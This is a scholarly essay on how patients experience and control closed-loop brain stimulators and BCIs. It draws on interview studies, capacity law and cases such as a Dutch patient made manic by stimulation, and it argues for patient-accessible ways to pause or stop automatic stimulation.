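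Schönau and colleagues developed their concept of trust for BCIs that send artificial sensations to the brain, such as the touch of a cup. Walton (2021), in *The Development of Self-Trust in DBS Patients*, sees an opportunity to extend it to people with deep brain stimulators. It needs some adjustment because the feedback these people doubt could be an emotion or an impulse instead of a touch.

Responsibility fits Cora's case least well. Schönau and colleagues describe it mainly as control over a movement made through a device, but Cora did not ask for more stimulation and could not have known it was coming. She can exercise control only when she consents to the treatment, agrees on its limits with her clinician, or pauses it.

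The map is also based on the user's own experience. If Cora never realizes that the device acted at the funeral, she may have nothing to report under any of its headings. Schönau and colleagues recognize that a person's perception can differ from outside evidence, but they choose to focus on perception. To study a stimulator that acts unnoticed, a researcher would also need outside evidence, such as a stimulation log and observations from people close to the patient.

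So far the map rests on philosophical argument and invented cases. Schönau and colleagues outline an interview tool based on it, whose questions researchers would have to adapt to each device and illness. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* notes that a patient and a researcher may use "autonomy" differently, one to mean independence and the other self-determination, so the wording of the questions will matter.

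### When there is no act to judge

Laboratory measures of agency assume that a person does something at a particular moment. The comparison account starts with a command, a rating depends on an action, and intentional binding requires an action and an effect whose timing the person can judge. An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease provides none of these. Its current may rise gradually while the patient is reading, and because the patient sent no command, the brain has no prediction to compare with the result.

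Asking this patient "Did you feel in control of that change?" would also produce an ambiguous answer, because "no" could mean either that the change felt imposed or that the patient felt nothing. An epilepsy patient whose implant delivers hundreds of unfelt bursts a day could not answer the question about any single burst.

Researchers could still ask patients to press a key with adaptive stimulation on and then off, and compare their agency ratings or intentional binding. That would test whether stimulation changes patients' sense of agency over their own movements. To find out whether patients feel any control over the stimulator itself, researchers would have to ask about longer periods: whether patients can tell when it is acting, understand why, and believe they could stop it.

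## What patients say about living with automatic control

Interviews can cover the months of ordinary life that laboratory tests of agency leave out, but researchers have so far interviewed few people who had lived with a device that both read their brain activity and acted on it. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, a 2024 review, collected 36 studies in which people described using brain stimulators, BCIs and similar devices. Of these, 26 were about deep brain stimulation, mostly for Parkinson's disease.

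The review cites only two studies of closed-loop devices that use AI. In one, researchers asked people with conventional stimulators to imagine a closed-loop version. In the other, the implant warned its users about seizures but could not stimulate. The most recent of the 36 studies dates from 2021, four years before the FDA approved adaptive deep brain stimulation.

The studies that bear most directly on automatic control differ in how much of it their participants had experienced.

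| Device | Participants | Method | Experience of automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure-warning implant | 6 patients | One interview each | Automatic warnings, no stimulation |
| RNS | 12 patients and their carers | Interviews and observed clinic visits | Automatic stimulation, usually unfelt |
| RNS or surgery to remove brain tissue | 31 participants | 18 interviews and 22 observed visits | Automatic stimulation in the RNS group only |
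| Adaptive deep brain stimulation, in trials | 21 patients | Interviews before and after surgery | Some had used it, others were still waiting |
| Conventional stimulation for Parkinson's disease | 52 patients | Up to three interviews each | None |
| Conventional stimulation for depression or OCD | 15 patients | Focus group and telephone interviews | Imagined only |

### A warning that leaves the decision to the patient

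For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 people in Australia who received an experimental implant for epilepsy. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent recordings to a unit below the collarbone. An algorithm trained on each person's own recordings searched for activity that tends to come before a seizure, and a handheld device signalled the forecast with lights and sounds. The patient then decided what to do, such as taking medication or moving somewhere safe. The researchers interviewed five of the six in person, for about an hour on average, and one by email.

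Gilbert and colleagues report that four of the six patients felt more in control. One man said he could "push on" with what he wanted to do, such as playing cricket. A woman who could now bake and bathe safely came to regard the implant as part of herself, saying "it became me". In the published excerpts, the other two spoke of greater confidence, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as closely linked to control. These patients gained control over their daily lives but did not describe controlling the implant.

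A fifth patient had the opposite experience. Her handset was "always beeping and always red", and she felt she had no control over what she was going to do. She had had seizures since she was 16 and had coped by pretending they didn't exist. The warnings made her feel ill all the time, and she became depressed again. The remaining patient ignored the warnings and carried on as usual.

Ignoring the warnings fully overrode the implant, because it had no other way to affect what happened. Someone with an adaptive stimulator cannot cancel a change in current by ignoring it. The distressed woman was just as free to ignore every warning, yet she felt powerless, so leaving a decision to patients does not guarantee that they will feel in control of it.

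Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors might decline to implant such devices in people who already struggle to reconcile their illness with their self-image, at least until researchers understand the risk better. That is a large restriction to base mainly on one patient's experience. Gilbert and colleagues also recommend preparing people for the possible effects, and this would exclude nobody. Designers could also let patients choose when forecasts reach them, for instance by letting them silence the alarm at home.

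The woman who felt that the implant had become part of her also said that with the device "nothing could stop me". Gilbert and colleagues interpret this as a possibly distorted view of her own abilities. An interview can't establish whether the device's forecasts were accurate enough to justify her confidence. Some people with epilepsy could check a forecast against their aura, a natural warning of a seizure, but people without auras have only the device to rely on.

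That detail comes from a follow-up article on the same trial, *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* (2018). It argues that keeping patients "in the decisional loop" can improve their lives but also has risks. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes on average and used open questions, such as what it was like to live with or without the device.

The article also mentions that such implants could, in theory, release a drug automatically. A patient who dreaded the alarms might prefer that, since she would no longer have to act on each one. But she could no longer override the device by ignoring it, so she would need a separate way to stop the drug.

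### Living with a stimulator that nobody feels

The RNS System acts by itself. For *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* (2021), Haeusermann and colleagues observed clinic visits at one academic medical center and interviewed 12 patients and their carers. Participants generally did not attribute changes in the patients' personality or self-perception to the implant or its stimulation.

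The carers' answers strengthen this finding, because families may notice a gradual change in temperament that the patient misses. Still, patients rarely feel RNS working, and seizures, epilepsy drugs and relief from seizures can all affect mood, so patients and carers could easily have attributed a subtle effect of stimulation to one of these instead. The researchers also recruited participants through a clinic that was treating people with RNS, where they were less likely to meet anyone who had stopped using it.

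The implant did change how patients understood their illness. Its recordings gave them and their clinicians something to look at together and a common vocabulary for discussing seizures. Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self* (2021) reports the researchers' view that design choices, including the interface and the options for using the data, may unintentionally affect how patients understand their brains. The researchers also warned that future implants might deliberately alter personality or behavior to treat psychiatric illness. Reassuring answers about an epilepsy implant are weak evidence of how patients would experience a device with that purpose.

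These answers need not conflict with those of the UCSF patients who likened access to their stimulation to mind control, because the two groups were answering different questions. A patient can report that an implant has not changed who they are and still dislike the idea that someone else could use it to change them.

Some patients find reassurance in being able to reverse the decision to have an implant. *Patient experiences of resection versus responsive neurostimulation for drug-resistant epilepsy* (2024) reports interviews with 11 patients with RNS and seven who had had brain tissue removed to treat their seizures. Most were interviewed with their carers. The surgical patients emphasized that the loss of tissue was permanent, but saw the operation as a possible cure. The RNS patients emphasized that the device can be removed. They expected it mainly to relieve their epilepsy, and saw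 its recordings as a possible extra benefit for diagnosis.

This kind of reversibility requires another operation to remove the implant, so a patient who wants to stop stimulation in daily life needs the magnet instead. Removal also may not restore the brain to its earlier state if years of stimulation have changed it. Patients were also explaining a choice they had already made, and people tend to remember the reasons that support their choices.

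### Answers from adaptive stimulation trials

For *Participant perceptions of changes in psychosocial domains* (2023), Merner, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues asked people directly about automatic changes in stimulation. They approached 23 participants in five American trials of adaptive deep brain stimulation, and 21 agreed. Eight had Parkinson's disease, five had OCD, four had Tourette's syndrome, three had essential tremor and one had dystonia, which causes involuntary muscle contractions. The researchers interviewed each person before surgery or before the device was active, and again about six months after surgery.

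The interviewers explained that the device changes stimulation automatically in response to brain activity, and asked participants how they felt about this. Seventeen had no concerns. Two others were not worried but wanted to be able to switch the stimulator on and off in case of sudden side effects. The last two thought their reactions to changes in stimulation made them poor candidates for adaptive mode. Nobody said that automatic changes would make them feel like a robot, a common worry in the ethics literature. One man had jokingly called himself a "cyborg" at an airport and was looking forward to being one of the first people with the adaptive system.

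He was looking forward to adaptive stimulation because he did not have it yet. The five trials were at different stages, and some participants had not received adaptive stimulation by the second interview. Some of the 17 people without concerns may therefore have been judging only a description of it. Someone who has never had the current adjust automatically cannot know whether the changes will be noticeable or come at awkward moments.

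For one participant with essential tremor, thinking about their hands, or just paying attention to them, activated the stimulation. This gave the participant a form of control over the stimulator that they had not asked for and could hardly avoid using, since trying not to think about their hands also meant thinking about them. Switching the stimulator off would have prevented the unwanted stimulation, but it would also have removed the treatment for the tremor. The research team was working on a solution.

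The same participant described a study visit when stimulation briefly went so high that it felt like a stroke: "I lost total control of my body." They believed that somebody had changed the settings by mistake. If so, a person adjusting the device, rather than the algorithm, caused the most frightening loss of control in these interviews, and an off switch within the patient's reach would have been useful. The clinical team assured the participant that stimulation could never go high enough to cause permanent damage.

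Eighteen of the 21 participants described benefits to their autonomy, and none regretted the surgery. One could cut up a steak again, and another could play golf for the first time in six years. These substantial improvements come from controlling symptoms, which continuous stimulation can also do, so they reveal little about how people feel when an algorithm decides how much current they receive. Some participants also described new kinds of dependence. One person with OCD felt reliant on stimulation to manage anxiety.

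The researchers did not work at the clinics, which probably made it easier for participants to complain. But the study is too small to rule out uncommon harms. Merner and colleagues cite estimates that between 1% and 15% of people develop problems with impulse control after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, the usual target in Parkinson's disease. Only nine of the 21 participants had electrodes there, and even if the true rate were 15%, a group of nine would include no cases about 23% of the time. The study also did not report the views of carers, who may notice that someone has become impulsive before that person does.

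Accounts from people who use adaptive stimulation at home mostly concern symptoms. Busch and colleagues report that only three of the eight Berlin patients rated their well-being and movement significantly better during two weeks of adaptive stimulation, though six chose to keep it. In Medtronic's summary of ADAPT-PD, the common reasons for preferring it also concerned symptoms and side effects. The blogger who had to visit his clinic for every correction was complaining about control, which symptom ratings and lists of reasons like Medtronic's might not reveal.

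### Wanting less control over the settings

In *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) found, contrary to their prediction, that patients wanted less control over a stimulator once they had learned to live with it. They recruited 52 of 59 consecutive patients with Parkinson's disease who were about to receive conventional stimulators, and interviewed them before surgery and three and six months afterward. Recruiting consecutive patients made the sample less dependent on enthusiasts than most in this field.

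At each of three interviews, patients rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to control the programming of their stimulator, and explained their answer. Their ratings fell significantly over the six months. The researchers also sorted the explanations of the 39 patients with recordings of all three interviews.

| What patients said they wanted | Before surgery | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
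| Full control, including the settings | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the clinical team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| No control beyond switching on and off | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many patients expressed more than one wish. At six months, 30 of the 39 gave reasons for wanting no control and 12 gave reasons for wanting full control, so at least three gave both kinds of reason in the same interview. The two wishes can be compatible, since someone might want to raise the current on a bad day and still be glad that a specialist had chosen the settings.

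The last category, which the researchers called "no control", includes the ability to switch the stimulator on and off, so the rise from 53.8% to 76.9% does not mean that patients were willing to give up their off switch. Before surgery, several patients regarded being able to turn the stimulator on and off as no control, but by the end of the study they felt it gave them primary control.

Patients who wanted full control hoped to adjust the stimulation as their symptoms fluctuated and to make fewer trips to the clinic. One patient said, "I don't want someone else having a remote telling me what to do." Patients who wanted no control trusted the clinical team, doubted they were qualified, or feared hurting themselves or breaking the device.

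Patients came to want less control over the stimulator and felt more in control of their lives. The two changes were only weakly correlated (−0.31), so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Perhaps people lose interest in the settings once the treatment lets them do what they want. They may also discover how difficult programming is. Neither change was related to improvement on the standard test of movement, although many patients said they felt more in control of their lives because their symptoms were better controlled.

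Six months into treatment with a stimulator, a clinician has usually had time to find good settings, and the disease has had little time to progress enough to make them inadequate. Merner and colleagues acknowledge that patients might want more control again as their symptoms progress. They also caution against applying the results to other groups, since three-quarters of the participants were men and most were white.

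More control is not always useful, however. *Lived experiences, depression, and quality of life in Korean women*, a 2025 interview study, includes a woman whose speech had become unclear after deep brain stimulation. Raising the settings did not help her speech and made her body move too much, so she had to lower them again. A handset can't do much for a patient in that position until the clinic gives her a better range of options.

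The patients in the Parkinson's study had no algorithm to pause, so their answers apply only indirectly to adaptive stimulation. They were also deciding how far to trust a person rather than software. One described a partnership with the clinician who programmed the device: "She knows the technology, but she doesn't know how I feel." Adaptive stimulation leaves some of the adjustments to software, which cannot ask the patient how they feel. A patient willing to leave the settings to this clinician might not want to leave them to an algorithm, or might accept the algorithm because the clinician had set its limits.

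### Imagining a device that decides

Klein and colleagues asked 15 people with conventional stimulators for depression or OCD what they thought of closed-loop control. Eight took part in a focus group and seven in individual interviews. *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of 73 publications by Kögel, Schmid and colleagues (2019), reports that some of the participants welcomed the idea, some were ambivalent and some opposed it in principle. Some expected to express themselves better with such a device, while others feared it would distort their sense of self.

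Participants also worried that if an algorithm adjusted their stimulation, other people might hold the device responsible for what they said or did. The 2024 review of interview studies describes the same kind of blame, and adds that people may suggest the device as a solution to relationship problems. A person who is angry for a good reason might then be told that they need an adjustment. A patient-controlled override would offer some protection, because a relative could suggest a change but not make it.

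Even so, Merner and colleagues note in their Parkinson's study that most of the 15 did not want sole or primary control of the stimulation and preferred to leave the settings to the clinical team. They were better informed than members of the public because they knew what stimulation was like, but they had never experienced stimulation that changed by itself. Attitudes can shift considerably with experience. In the Parkinson's study, nine more of the 39 patients gave reasons for wanting no control at six months than before surgery.

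Kögel and colleagues describe a similar exercise in which researchers showed a video of a brain-controlled robotic arm to ten people with conditions such as ALS and paralysis. The viewers hoped for independence and privacy, but some feared becoming dependent on the people who would maintain the system. A video cannot show viewers what it is like to use the arm when it makes a mistake, such as reaching for the wrong cup.

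People who have used a BCI can be unsure how much of the result they caused. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, a 2025 study, seven people used a commercial electrode headset to send commands by imagining movements. All reported only partial or low control. One partly credited "an algorithm or an artificial intelligence or whatever you call it". For three, the feeling of control depended on the feedback they received.

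Two of the seven participants had volunteered because they were friends with one of the researchers. Friends might be expected to give generous answers, which makes the low ratings more convincing. The uncertainty also matters for override, because a user who cannot tell a decoder's mistake from a lapse in their own concentration may keep trying harder when they should stop the device.

### Satisfaction is easier to ask about

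Most research on BCI users has examined whether the technology works for them. Of the 58 publications in Kögel and colleagues' review that involved people with experience of a BCI, 48 used quantitative methods, usually to measure things like accuracy, workload, ease of use and satisfaction. They found comparatively little in-depth research on how users experience themselves. Only five of the 73 publications in the full review included carers or relatives.

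Interview studies address control more directly, but often in terms of autonomy, which was central to 20 of the 36 studies in the 2024 review. Some participants felt freer and more independent, while others felt dependent on technology and medical support. Some preferred to leave control of the device to professionals, and some thought they had received too little information before agreeing to an implant. The review mentions agency mainly as a benefit users describe, alongside independence, and none of its four main groups of themes concerns stopping or overriding a device.

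Dressing without help, consenting to surgery and pausing an algorithm are different matters, and a patient could be content with two of them but not the third. The review calls for research that separates the components of autonomy, such as authenticity and control over one's behavior. Schönau and colleagues try to do something similar with their four-part map of agency.

Patients can also be satisfied while lacking control, because a patient who feels well has little reason to use the off switch and may not know where it is or what would happen if they used it. Small samples are less likely to include dissatisfied patients. The review includes a person who said of their implant, "I wish I could pull it out!" and another with Parkinson's disease who developed mania and depression after stimulation and attempted suicide. These patients had conventional stimulators. An adaptive stimulator might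 detect and correct such an effect, or it might produce one while reacting to the wrong signal. A study of six or 12 people would probably miss either.

Volunteers for experimental implants may also be unusually hopeful, and those who leave a trial are harder to interview afterward. One of the 36 studies did examine how 16 participants experienced the end of their involvement in brain-implant research. All 36 studies took place in Western countries, and none followed users for more than a year.

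Spagnolo and Spitale (2025) interviewed people who had lived with deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease for short, medium and long periods. The study compared different people at a single point in time, so it could not show how one person's attitude changes over the years. It focused on satisfaction, concerns and emotions after surgery.

*Beyond the Numbers*, a 2026 study, draws on interviews with ten people who received deep brain stimulation for OCD. It recommends letting family and friends attend programming sessions, partly because patients' judgment of their own progress may depend on how they feel about a life without symptoms. Relatives could also add useful observations about an adaptive stimulator, though a patient might find it harder to say in front of them that the treatment felt wrong.

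Researchers could learn more about override by asking patients about particular occasions, such as when they last wanted to stop the device, whether they did, and what happened next. With an adaptive stimulator, researchers could then compare the answers with the record of when the algorithm was running. The record would look the same for someone who never paused because nothing went wrong and someone who wanted to pause but could not find the handset, but their accounts would be very different.

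## Who should have the final say

Many of the Parkinson's patients who wanted no say over their stimulator's settings still expected to switch it on and off themselves. The case for guaranteeing patients that power over an automatic device rests on a short argument:

1. A competent patient may refuse treatment at any time.
2. Each automatic adjustment is treatment.
3. Therefore, a competent patient must always be able to stop the automatic adjustments.

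The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a right to refuse includes a practical way to use it in time. Someone who takes tablets can refuse by not swallowing the next one, but someone who must wait three weeks for a clinic to reprogram an implant keeps receiving the treatment they have refused.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only a power to stop treatment. It does not entitle anyone to more current or to settings a clinician considers unsafe, because refusing a treatment is different from demanding one.

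### Manic with stimulation, bedridden without it

Competence is a difficult standard to apply when the treatment itself affects it. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes such a case in the Netherlands. Three years after starting deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, a 62-year-old man became manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood-stabilizing drug did not help. Changing the stimulation settings restored his judgment but left him bedridden, and no setting gave him both judgment and movement.

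When stimulation causes mania, doctors can often relieve it by lowering the current or using a different contact on the electrode, according to the review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*. This man had run out of such options. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) later wrote that the room to adjust his stimulation had narrowed as the disease progressed.

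The patient could leave his stimulator off and live in a nursing home, with a clear mind but severe disability, or turn it on and live on a psychiatric ward, with mania but reasonable movement. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, because they considered him competent then. He chose stimulation, which would leave him no longer competent, and his legal commitment to the hospital followed his own wishes.

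*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) examines cases like this under the Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales. The Act presumes that adults have capacity. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. Meier and D'Sa propose that when a patient with a brain stimulator fails this test, clinicians should switch the device to its opposite state and test again. They base this on the Act's requirement to take all practicable steps to help a patient decide.

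Their proposal suggests that if a manic patient in the Dutch man's position asked staff to stop stimulation, they should do so as long as a short interruption is safe. Stopping would restore his capacity, and they could then ask him again, so his incapacity is a poor reason to refuse. The greater danger is that a manic patient feels wonderful and never asks. A stop button does not protect him, so somebody else must be able to interrupt stimulation.

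An adaptive stimulator would probably not have solved the Dutch patient's problem, since no level of current gave him both sound judgment and the ability to move. If changes in the current had kept switching him between his two states, he might have gone from competent to incompetent within hours.

### Two competent answers

Stimulation can also change what people choose without making them incompetent. Meier and D'Sa invent a patient called Ruth, whose stimulator controls her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She has bowel cancer. One operation would make her life easier without removing the cancer, and a harder one might remove it. She thinks the harder operation is not worth the risk when the stimulator is on but feels able to face it when the stimulator is off, and she passes the capacity test both times.

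Meier and D'Sa set out five ways to decide which answer to follow.

| Strategy | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice made in the device's usual state | It reflects how the patient lives most of the time | The usual state may change later |
| Follow the latest choice | The patient has had the most time to reflect | It may capture a passing state |
| Follow the earliest choice | The patient often makes it in the device's usual state | The patient has had the least time and information, and the law would have to change |
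| Show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state | It gives the most detailed picture of what they want | It takes a lot of time, and the patient has no neutral state from which to judge |
| Redesign the options until both answers agree | It removes the conflict | It may leave too little choice |

The paper does not rank the strategies, because a ranking would depend on what makes a choice authentic, which philosophers disagree about. English law already gives priority to the latest competent decision.

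That rule works better for a pause button than for cancer surgery. Suppose a patient pauses adaptive mode whenever strong stimulation makes her restless, and resumes it whenever she stiffens. Each choice has minor consequences and she can soon undo it, even though she may look inconsistent. Checking her answer in both states matters more for a decision she cannot undo, such as having the implant removed.

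The check requires waiting for the effects of stimulation to wear off, which can take up to a few hours, and this interval without stimulation may be dangerous for someone with a psychiatric illness. Meier and D'Sa stress that clinicians may recommend the check to a competent patient but cannot insist on it.

### Does every adjustment need consent?

Tesink and colleagues describe a hypothetical woman with depression whose implant learns from her brain activity. She has agreed to stimulation that acts on the same brain system as her earlier antidepressants. After several months, the algorithm starts stimulating her reward circuits instead. This averts a depressive episode, but she becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. Tesink and colleagues compare the algorithm to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst and decides during the operation to perform a second,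 non-urgent procedure. They argue that consent to a device that adapts is not "carte blanche" for whatever it does.

The comparison is persuasive for a controller that can learn to stimulate in ways nobody discussed with the patient. It is much weaker for Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, which adjusts the current between two limits by a fixed rule. A patient can agree to the rule and the limits in advance, much as people accept a cardiac pacemaker without approving each pulse.

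Not everyone in the field finds this sufficient. Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all working on adaptive stimulation, for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020). One doubted that patients could robustly consent to moment-to-moment changes, because "it's almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point".

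A competent patient may refuse to continue automatic stimulation even if the whole course counts as one treatment, so the case for a stop control does not depend on settling this dispute. Counting every adjustment as a separate treatment would support a stronger right, to approve each one. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls it impractical to ask a user before each stimulation when the device must act several times a day. An epilepsy implant may act hundreds of times a day. Tesink and colleagues add that waiting for a doctor's approval could harm a patient who needs a quick response to a seizure.

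*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* offers a more workable standard. Patients can safely delegate decisions about how to reach a goal, and some decisions about which goal to pursue first, but delegation is a problem when they cannot understand, assess, challenge or interrupt what the system does. A pause button only lets them interrupt. Tesink and colleagues point out that a patient and a doctor may both be able to switch a device off without knowing that they should.

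One researcher Muñoz and colleagues interviewed suggested that the device could alert patients before lowering stimulation so they could override the change. Such alerts would be unbearable in a mode that adjusts stimulation several times a minute. A warning that the current had been stuck at its upper or lower limit all day would be less intrusive and probably more useful.

### When illness may be behind the pause

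A person with depression might switch off a stimulator because of its side effects, or because their depression makes them believe they do not deserve to recover. The handset cannot detect which reason applies. The diagnosis does not settle whether the person's choice should stand, because the legal test is whether they are able to make that particular decision. Someone in an experimental trial of stimulation for addiction might pause the treatment to enjoy a drug, because of the craving it was meant to control. Yet an implant that suppressed a competent person's desires and gave them no way to stop it would be hard to defend as medicine.

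These conflicts are easier to manage if the device offers more than one way to stop. A pause that returns the patient to fixed stimulation could take effect immediately, without the patient having to give a reason. The patient could also switch off all stimulation, but because this can bring on a severe relapse, it could prompt a call from the clinic. Patients who know that the clinic hears about every switch-off may hesitate to use this option. *Next-Generation Neuromodulation for Anxiety*, a 2026 review, describes trials of closed-loop stimulation for depression and OCD in which research teams could test such arrangements.

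Clinicians should also hesitate to treat a patient's pause as a symptom. A researcher told Muñoz and colleagues how adaptive stimulation for OCD could go wrong. The device might mistake a patient's happiness at a family wedding for the start of mania and change the stimulation, causing the depression or OCD to return. The patient would be right to pause the algorithm then, and a doctor who attributed the pause to the illness would be dismissing the best evidence of the error.

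Several researchers wanted to limit how much stimulation patients with OCD could give themselves. This stimulation often targets part of the brain's reward system, and they feared that patients might overuse it. One approved of letting these patients switch the device on and off but not change its strength. That restriction is compatible with the argument for patient control, which supports letting patients refuse stimulation but not letting them increase it.

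### Switching stimulation by thought

*Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics* (Brown, Moore and colleagues, 2016) defends a far more direct kind of control, which it calls volitional. In the system it considers, a person with Parkinson's disease could raise or lower stimulation with a mental command, which extra implanted sensors would detect.

Brown and colleagues describe a hypothetical 64-year-old user, Janet Parsons. Stimulation steadies her hands but impairs her speech, so during a presentation at work she might prefer to shake and speak clearly. An automatic stimulator would not take that preference into account. They think the best design would run automatically until she told it to stop, because she may be a better judge than the device of what she needs at that moment.

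In the next scenario, Janet has turned up her stimulation to drive, and her grandchildren are being noisy in the back. She lowers it so that she can scold them, then sees debris in her lane. The stimulation takes several seconds to rise again. She hits the debris and swerves into another car, whose driver breaks a leg.

Brown and colleagues argue that Janet's duties would vary with the device. With continuous stimulation, she could reasonably expect her tremor to stay under control and could drive. With automatic stimulation that she could not predict, she might have to act as though she had no implant and not drive. With thought control, she might be able to drive but should avoid lowering the current. But after enough practice, the command might become a reflex, so that the mere urge to speak lowered the stimulation. Brown and colleagues ask whether anyone can have a duty to maintain a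 particular state of mind.

Janet's right to refuse treatment doesn't extend to driving with a tremor, so she may stop the stimulation only once she has stopped the car. Although the crash seems to show that the device should sometimes refuse a command to stop, the decision could still be hers. Engineers could let her lock the current before a journey and release it with a physical switch, which would protect other drivers from a stop command triggered by a stray thought.

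Controlling the stimulation by thought also carries a risk for Janet herself. High stimulation can cause mania, which can be enjoyable. Brown and colleagues worry that she could become "hijacked", with the stimulation making her want to keep it high. They suggest giving her a stimulation "budget" based on how much tremor the sensors detect, though she could inflate it by constantly attempting delicate tasks that make her hands shake.

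They are less sure about asking her to switch off stimulation before important decisions, because someone would have to define which decisions were important, and she might change her mind when stimulation resumed. They expect severe psychological effects to be rare.

### Patients who cannot act

Brown and colleagues also cite the real case of a patient with Tourette's syndrome who adjusted his own stimulation with a handset. Above a certain level, he became anxious and childlike and cowered in a corner of his room. Lowering the current ended the episode, but he remembered nothing of it. A patient in that state may be unable to use the control or to report the problem afterward.

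*The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues, 2016) discusses people with ALS who can no longer move even their eyes. A BCI that spells words might give such a person their only say in their own care. They could not veto its output with a glance, and a command that shut the speller down would also remove their means of asking for it back. A safer stop would suspend the output for a few minutes and then let the user choose whether to resume.

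If the patient cannot act, a carer or clinician has to. One researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues wanted doctors to have a remote button for turning stimulation off or down, but immediately saw the objection: "that's like a doctor controlling remotely". Another thought clinicians should need the patient's permission every time. No design can satisfy both researchers when the patient is too ill to give permission, unless the patient gave it in advance.

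### Instructions written in advance

Muñoz and colleagues recommend that patients and clinicians agree, as part of the consent process, on when a clinician may step in, and that patients choose a carer who can help. They could put this agreement in writing. For example, a man with OCD who has already had one manic episode from stimulation could instruct the clinic to lower his stimulation to a stated level, even if he objects, when he has slept less than three hours a night for three nights and both his sister and his psychiatrist believe he is manic.

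A patient can revoke an advance instruction at any time while he is competent. Meier and D'Sa note that the law does not let an earlier competent decision bind a patient who still has capacity, and that changing this would take a new legal mechanism. The dispute is over whether he can also revoke the instruction when he is manic. Letting him do so would defeat the instruction when he needs it, but preventing him would give the final say to whoever judges his capacity.

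For that reason, the two people who trigger the instruction should not also decide whether he is competent to cancel it. An independent assessor would be a better choice. His sister should not be able to cancel it alone either, since he asked her to recognize his mania, not to replace his judgment with hers.

Once the lower current has ended the mania, the clinic can ask the man whether he still stands by what he wrote. This check is impossible with brain surgery and slow with many drugs. He may no longer agree with the instruction. The Dutch patient, when his mind was clear, preferred the stimulation that made him manic. The man also needs to renew the instruction regularly, because a current that was tolerable when he wrote it may leave him much worse off after his condition has changed.

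### Partners, tools and capacities

Approved stimulators give patients some control within limits that clinicians set, but this compromise remains unsettled. When Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation, compared with 91% for data privacy and 83% for safety. The interviewers had asked specifically about automatic adjustment, so the 57% figure does not show how many would have mentioned the subject unprompted.

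The researchers also disagreed about how serious the problem was. One thought trials had largely addressed it by giving patients a controller that let them return to conventional stimulation at any time. Another said that patients trusted the researchers and did not feel their agency was in question. Others wanted to limit clinicians' access as well as patients'. Muñoz and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on the patient's preferences and the part of the brain involved. People with essential tremor, for instance, could have more freedom to adjust their stimulation than people with OCD.

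Goering, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Staying in the Loop*, question the idea that patient and device are in a contest. They worry that closing the loop in psychiatric treatment may take the person "out of the loop" in areas of life where conscious control seems essential to being an agent. They respond with relational agency, the view that people exercise agency through relationships that support or hinder them, and extend those relationships to include ones with neural devices.

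Brown (2019) argues in *Modulating Agency* that some users form partnerships with their stimulators and need particular skills to manage them, which he calls an "agential competence". He also argues that the design of each part of a closed-loop system, from recording brain activity to triggering stimulation, affects whether users can trust it. On this view, a pause button is only one of the things that keep a patient in control, along with training and a family that knows what to look for.

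*Deep brain stimulation and relational agency*, a reply to Brown, agrees that stimulators are more than props and less than fellow agents, but calls for careful thought about what it means to have a relationship with one. *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies* asks Goering and colleagues for clearer concepts of agency and identity.

Relational agency explains well how a wife can help her husband manage his stimulator without taking it over, but it does not determine what should happen when she thinks he is manic and he says he has never felt better.

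Roskies (2015), in *Agency and intervention*, takes a view she calls "deflationary", seeing no evidence that brain stimulation threatens the general concept of a responsible agent, though it can diminish agency in particular people. She imagines a man, Harry, whose decisions don't become actions because a connection in his brain is damaged. A neuroscientist detects each decision and sends a pulse past the damage, so that Harry does what he has decided to do. The intervention restores his agency, even though it is constant.

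For Roskies, whether an intervention occurs matters less than how it affects a person's capacities, such as acting for reasons, resisting impulses and reassessing one's own intentions. On this view, the Dutch case is so hard because stimulation restored the man's ability to move but took away his ability to judge. The view also implies that turning a stimulator off can reduce agency, if it leaves someone too depressed to do anything. But patients' right to refuse treatment doesn't depend on the treatment being bad for them, so a competent person may stop a stimulator even if it improves every capacity Roskies lists.

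### Answering for a veto not used

Giving users a way to stop a device also gives them responsibility for how they use it. Kellmeyer and colleagues compare two versions of an epilepsy implant. One responds to a rising risk of seizures without alerting the patient, while the other shows her the risk as a traffic light. If the light turns red and she keeps cycling, she may be morally and legally accountable for a resulting crash. If the implant gives her no warning, she bears some responsibility for having agreed to use it but is not accountable for that particular seizure.

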